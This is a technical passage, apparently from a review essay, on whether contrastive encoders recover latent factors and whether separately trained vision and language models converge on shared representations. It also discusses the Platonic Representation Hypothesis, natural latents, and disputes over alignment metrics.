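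In simulations with ten factors, Rusak and colleagues fixed Λᵢ at 5 for half of them and tried a range of values for the rest. InfoNCE failed to recover the more variable half (R² near zero), while AnInfoNCE recovered both halves. They then generated images of handwritten digits from ten factors whose Λᵢ were evenly spaced from 5 to 50. AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

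The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so as a proxy Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the representation which augmentations an image had undergone, where chance is 50%. On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised the average accuracy of this readout from 57.7% to 80.5% but lowered image classification accuracy from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it raised readout accuracy from 74.4% to 79.3% and lowered classification accuracy from 68.2% to 59.0%. These figures come from an intermediate layer, as is usual in practice. At the final layer, which the theorem describes, ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%.

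Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that approximate inversion could explain why contrastive representations are useful. The results on photographs are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the encoders that kept more information about the augmented factors did worse on the standard task. Part of InfoNCE's success may come from discarding factors that don't matter for classification.

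Rusak and colleagues trace the conflict to the augmentations. When they made pairs by changing the true factors directly, AnInfoNCE improved recovery without reducing classification accuracy. With augmented digits, partners' factors did not follow a bell curve and sometimes clustered around two separate values, which no choice of Λᵢ can represent. In rendered scenes, AnInfoNCE improved both recovery and accuracy when they used a single augmentation, such as colour distortion, but the trade-off appeared when they combined several. A single augmentation works poorly for photographs, though, since classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 48.6% with colour distortion alone.

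### Factors that never vary within a pair

AnInfoNCE requires every factor to vary at least a little. Zaliaduonis and colleagues studied what happens when some factors stay fixed. This violates their diversity condition, which requires that partners can reach every region the data occupy.

Under this violation, the loss favours a distorted representation over every rotation. Write z = (u, v), where u contains the factors that partners share and v the others. Now shrink v slightly and rescale the result to length one:

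h(u, v) = (u, λv) / ‖(u, λv)‖, with λ just below 1.

Since partners share u and both lie on the unit sphere, their v parts have equal length. The dot product of their outputs is therefore

( ‖u‖² + λ² v·ṽ ) / ( ‖u‖² + λ² ‖v‖² ).

Unless the partners are identical, v·ṽ is smaller than ‖v‖², so reducing λ raises the fraction. For example, if ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² are both 0.5 and v·ṽ is 0.25, the dot product is 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.78 at λ = 0.9. Shrinking v therefore improves alignment. It also makes the outputs less uniform, but near λ = 1 this effect grows only with the square of the change in λ, while the gain in alignment grows in proportion to the change. A small enough shrinkage therefore lowers the total loss. Every rotation has the same loss as leaving z unchanged, so the distorted map has a lower loss than any rotation. According to von Kügelgen's result, a flexible enough encoder will end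 up with a representation that ignores v.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the prediction on five generative processes, using points on an ordinary sphere described by three coordinates. When all three coordinates varied within pairs, a general-purpose encoder reached an R² of at least 0.99 on all five processes. They then kept one coordinate the same within every pair.

| Generative process | Full variation | One coordinate fixed | One coordinate fixed, encoder mirrors g |
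|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (x = z) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | none available |
| Rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In the identity process, the observations are the factors themselves, so an encoder that copied its input would have scored 1.00, but the trained encoder scored 0.06. Poor optimisation does not explain this, because the encoder's loss was 5.71, lower than the 6.06 of the encoder in the last column that recovered the factors. Recovering the shared coordinate alone would have given an R² of about 0.33, so a linear readout could not recover even that. This is compatible with von Kügelgen's guarantee, which allows the encoder to bend the shared part arbitrarily. The spiral was less affected, but its results varied widely between runs.

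With ten factors and a linear generative process, fixing a single factor reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02.

### Why the mismatches of 2021 did so little damage

Holding one factor in ten fixed ruined recovery in this experiment, while Zimmermann and colleagues changed the whole pair distribution and recovery barely suffered. Their released code helps explain the difference. In *spaces.py*, the functions that sample normal, Laplace and generalised normal partners add noise to every factor. On the sphere, they then rescale the result to the right length. In the box, a function in *spaces_utils.py* redraws any value outside the limits. Partners can therefore land anywhere in the latent space, so all these mismatched distributions kept full support.

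Full support is only part of the explanation. In the simulations with normal noise on the sphere, the standard deviation was 0.05, so a partner more than 90 degrees away would be 20 standard deviations out. Training used about two billion pairs and almost certainly included none that far apart. The encoder must have learned the global layout from small steps that together connected the whole space. Rusak's simulations also kept full support, yet plain InfoNCE lost half the factors because the factors varied by different amounts. The 2021 mismatches changed the shape of the distribution of partners but used the same noise scale for every factor, so every factor still varied to a similar degree.

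Standard augmentations have neither property, which is consistent with the 45.51% result on 3DIdent. The 65.74% result has a different cause, because those pairs came from a normal distribution over all ten factors and only the spherical output was wrong.

### Architecture as a substitute for missing variation

The last column of the table above shows that a suitable encoder can make up for a factor that never varies. Zaliaduonis and colleagues designed these encoders to mirror each generative process. In the spiral process, for example, g rotates two coordinates by an angle proportional to the third, so the matching encoder estimates the third coordinate and rotates the other two back. This encoder cannot easily represent the distorted maps that would lower the loss further, so training settles on a map close to the true one.

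Changing the loss helped less. Zaliaduonis and colleagues drew the negatives from points that share the anchor's fixed coordinate, which removes the distorted map's advantage. Rotations then minimize the loss, but so do other maps, and R² reached only 0.60 to 0.65.

The mirrored encoders depend on knowledge that is rarely available. The spiral encoder, for instance, has the correct rate of rotation built in. Nobody can specify the process behind ordinary photographs this precisely, although convolutional networks encode some general facts about images, such as that nearby pixels are related and that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

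To test whether such general knowledge helps, Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three networks of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network classified the pictures best, followed by a vision transformer, which has weaker built-in assumptions about images, then a plain network that treats each picture as a list of numbers. The gap between the convolutional and plain networks widened when they removed cropping from the augmentations, which fits the idea that architecture matters more when pairs vary less. But classification accuracy is weak evidence of recovery, since Rusak and colleagues found that one improved while the other got worse on the same photographs.

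## From recovered factors to convergent representations

Suppose two encoders, f₁ and f₂, each meet the conditions of the 2021 theorem for the same latent factors. If x₁ and x₂ are observations of the same z, then f₁(x₁) = r₁A₁z and f₂(x₂) = r₂A₂z. Solving the first equation for z and substituting it into the second gives

f₂(x₂) = (r₂/r₁) A₂A₁ᵀ f₁(x₁).

The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so one representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, apart from scale. The equation relating them doesn't include the generative processes, so one encoder could train on photographs of the teapot and the other on exact written descriptions of the same scenes, and neither would need the other's data.

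Both kinds of observation must be lossless for this to work. The caption "a red teapot on the left" fits many positions and rotations, so no encoder can recover z from it. The two sets of positive pairs must also follow the same distribution, except that κ may differ, since that would only change the scale. The pairs must spread evenly in the same coordinates. If the photographs' pairs spread evenly in the true coordinates and the descriptions' pairs do so in stirred ones, each encoder recovers its own version of z, and no rotation relates the two. Finally, both encoders must reach the exact optimum, because models with close but unequal output distributions can have very different representations, as Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025.

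### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjectured that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this to happen across modalities too, such as images and text. They suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

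They also give a mathematical argument for contrastive learners. It concerns an idealised world made up of discrete events, in which every event has exactly one image and one caption, and each of these identifies the event. Positive pairs are observations that occur close together in time. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations is

f(a)·f(b) = log( p(a | b)/p(a) ) + c,

where c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Two captions occur together exactly as often as the two matching images, so the image encoder and the text encoder arrive at the same table of similarities, or kernel, up to a constant. The constant cancels when one converts dot products into distances. All distances between events therefore agree across the two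 encoders.

Under the 2021 assumptions this kernel has a simple form. The partner's density is exp(κ z·z̃)/C_p, and the uniform marginal density is 1/S, where S is the surface area of the sphere. The pointwise mutual information is therefore

log( p(z̃ | z)/p(z̃) ) = κ z·z̃ + log( S/C_p ).

In the earlier example of hues on a circle with κ = 2, the constant is −0.82. Identical hues are then 3.2 times as likely to be paired as chance would predict, and opposite hues only 0.06 times as likely. The argument from mutual information shows that the encoders agree at the optimum, whatever the events are. The 2021 theorem describes the same optimum and adds that the encoders agree on z.

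Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colour. They built one layout of colours from how often colours appear near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and took others from language models. Both kinds roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours. This is encouraging, but colour is a single, low-dimensional property that text describes unusually well.

Huh and colleagues cite the 2021 paper twice, first in the introduction, in a list of related arguments about representation learning. The second citation comes after they concede that their derivation fails if observations lose information or contain randomness. They respond that theory and experiments, including the 2021 paper, still suggest that practical contrastive learners pick up co-occurrence relations. This doesn't answer the worry about lost information, because the 2021 theorem also requires an injective generative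 process. Huh and colleagues also propose a weaker hypothesis, that the information two inputs share limits how well their representations can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions aligned better with the matching images.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) draw the connection to the 2021 theorem more directly. They argue that identifiability theory can show how convergence arises in self-supervised learning, but they call the theorem's assumptions unrealistic. The theory also extends beyond contrastive learning. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary supervised classifiers recover the latent factors up to a linear map if each class forms a von Mises-Fisher cluster.

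### A convergence theorem and the problem of identical pairs

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (October 2026) prove a convergence theorem that does not need a spherical latent space or a bell-shaped pair distribution. They study the LeJEPA family of joint-embedding predictive architectures, which pulls the outputs for paired inputs together while keeping the outputs as a whole spread out.

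The theorem assumes a finite set of world states, which each modality observes without loss. It also assumes that all modalities share one distribution of positive pairs over those states, and that the best encoder is unique up to rotation. Separately trained encoders then learn the same representation up to a rotation. This follows because a lossless observation only relabels the states, so every modality has the same optimisation problem, which by assumption has only one solution up to rotation.

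Uniqueness is therefore the harder condition to meet. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for encoders whose k outputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one. Such an encoder learns the k leading eigenvectors of a matrix of how often each pair of states occurs together. These eigenvectors are unique up to rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. The result shows that such encoders agree with each other but, unlike the 2021 theorem, does not show that they recover the true factors.

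Li (2026) replied to Balestriero and LeCun in November, in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. They recommend pairs that are "two observations of one scene", such as two captions of one photograph. But in their idealised model each observation determines the state, so both members of such a pair have the same state, and the pairs carry no information about how different states relate to each other. Every encoder gives both members identical outputs, so any encoder that meets the constraints on mean, variance and correlation is optimal. With 60 states and eight outputs, the set of optimal encoders has 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for 28. Two optimal encoders can be completely uncorrelated.

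Li objects that the most natural reading of the recommended pairs makes the uniqueness condition impossible to satisfy unless there are nearly as many outputs as states. Li doesn't claim that the theorem is false, since its formal statement also allows partners in different but related states, and uniqueness can then hold.

The 2021 theorem avoids this problem because κ is finite. A partner is close to z but almost never identical to it, so the pairs show which states are neighbours. In the earlier circle example, for instance, only the pairs can rule out the angle-doubling encoder.

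| Pairs | Average cosine between partners, true encoder | Average cosine, doubling encoder | Extra loss from doubling, with τ = 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| κ = 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| κ = 100 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 1.49 |
| Identical partners | 1 | 1 | 0 at any fixed τ |

As pairs become tighter, the cosines get closer, but the matching temperature also falls, which magnifies the remaining difference. The penalty disappears only when partners are identical.

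Balestriero and LeCun's experiments are informative even if the theorem doesn't cover them. Balestriero and LeCun measured alignment by neighbour overlap on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a text model, then calculated the share of items on both lists. Unrelated models score about 0.01, and two representations that differ only by a rotation would score 1. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.184 against the vision model DINOv2. An encoder of the same size trained to predict the next token of the same texts scored 0.111. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, with over 600 times as many parameters, scored 0.154.

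The comparison on identical texts is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters. The comparison with Qwen is harder to interpret because two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning model that had seen it. In a smaller run, replacing those texts with a paraphrase written without access to the image lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this problem and say that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's conditions.

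### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, has three parts. The first is that the world has low-dimensional summaries, meaning that only a little information about any system matters far away from it. The second is that humans use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and the third is that a wide range of minds would learn to use the same ones. In the standard example, a distant observer can learn nearly everything useful about a gas's trillions of molecules from its temperature and pressure.

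One could try to support the hypothesis with the 2021 theorem. If a few factors generate our observations, and different learners recover those factors up to a rotation, then the learners share a description that comes from the world rather than from their design.

This argument assumes the first part of the hypothesis. The theorem assumes a latent space with N dimensions and holds whether N is ten or ten million. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that identifiability concerns which structure one can recover, not which entities exist.

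The theorem has no bearing on the second part. It does not involve human concepts, and it allows a rotation that can mix colour with position in every output. Even the stricter results, which separate the factors, give no reason to expect that people have words for those factors.

The third part has some support, but only for learners that share a pair distribution. Minds with different bodies and goals would presumably treat different observations as related. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, changing the augmentations was enough to make an encoder encode the object's class instead of the background's hue. So the theorem shows that minds could converge under particular conditions, but not that a wide range of minds meets those conditions.

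Another mismatch is that the theorem's encoder recovers every factor, whereas an abstraction leaves most of them out. For example, inverting the process that generates a gas would give the position and velocity of each molecule, but the natural abstraction is the temperature.

Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents addresses this directly. In the simplest case, a variable Λ is a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

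- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ.

Two long series of tosses of the same biased coin come close to this. Either series reveals the coin's bias almost exactly, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one series from the other. The bias leaves out the order of heads and tails within each series.

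Suppose another mind makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains them with a different variable Γ, which also satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ. Then, given Γ, the value of Λ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Γ therefore determines the natural latent Λ, though Γ may contain other information as well. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of this result in which the conditions hold only approximately.

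This argument involves no training objective, sphere or particular pair distribution, but the agreement it gives is weaker, since two natural latents determine each other but need not preserve distances. The larger difference is that natural latents depend on factors that stay fixed within a pair, while such factors prevent recovery in the 2021 theorem. That theorem assumes full support, which means that a partner can fall anywhere. Any quantity that can be read exactly from either partner must then take the same value everywhere, so a positive pair's only exact natural latents are constants. Von Kügelgen's content factors are much closer to natural latents. Augmentation never changes them, so either view determines them, and they also satisfy mediation if each augmentation draws the style afresh.

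### How closely trained models agree

The 2021 theorem predicts far more than shared neighbours, because a rotation preserves every distance. Huh and colleagues found that alignment between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability, but neighbour overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

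The score also depends on the number of test images. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the test set from 256 images to 16,384. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models still agreed much more than chance. But the ten nearest images in a larger set are more similar to one another, and the models mostly disagreed about these finer distinctions.

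Researchers disagree about whether agreement on overall geometry grows with scale. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities and is unaffected by rotation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with their width. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recorded the best score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded this baseline.

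After this calibration, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and shuffling selects the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign in all four model families.

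They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. Their comparison includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and their results are sensitive to preprocessing. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the trends in CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 when they clipped extreme values first, as Huh and colleagues had done, but −1.00 and −0.92 when they did not.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested distances more directly. After removing differences in overall scale, it took the neighbours that a vision model and a language model share and gave each one less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. It did the same for a global structure, the shortest network of links connecting all the items. The table gives the share of the original score that remained after this weighting.

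| Tolerance | Weight of a link whose length differs by 10% | Shared neighbours | Shared network links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test lowers the score automatically, so the decline alone shows little. Agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the test became stricter, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations at both local and global scales, but much less on distances. The claim about global relations is weaker, because Shi et al. found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

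Theory does not predict equal distances for all of these models. For language models, Roeder and colleagues' result guarantees agreement only up to a linear map, which need not preserve distances. Distances can differ even between two contrastive learners. For a simple model with known pair probabilities, Shi and colleagues proved that InfoNCE and another contrastive loss produce distances in the same order, but one set is a nonlinear function of the other.

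If such a curve explained the mismatch between real vision and language models, the models could still share the same underlying order of distances between items. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting first a straight line and then an increasing curve of any shape to the two sets of squared distances. Across 136 pairs of models, the curve typically explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch than the line did. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from differences in which items are closer together and which are further apart.
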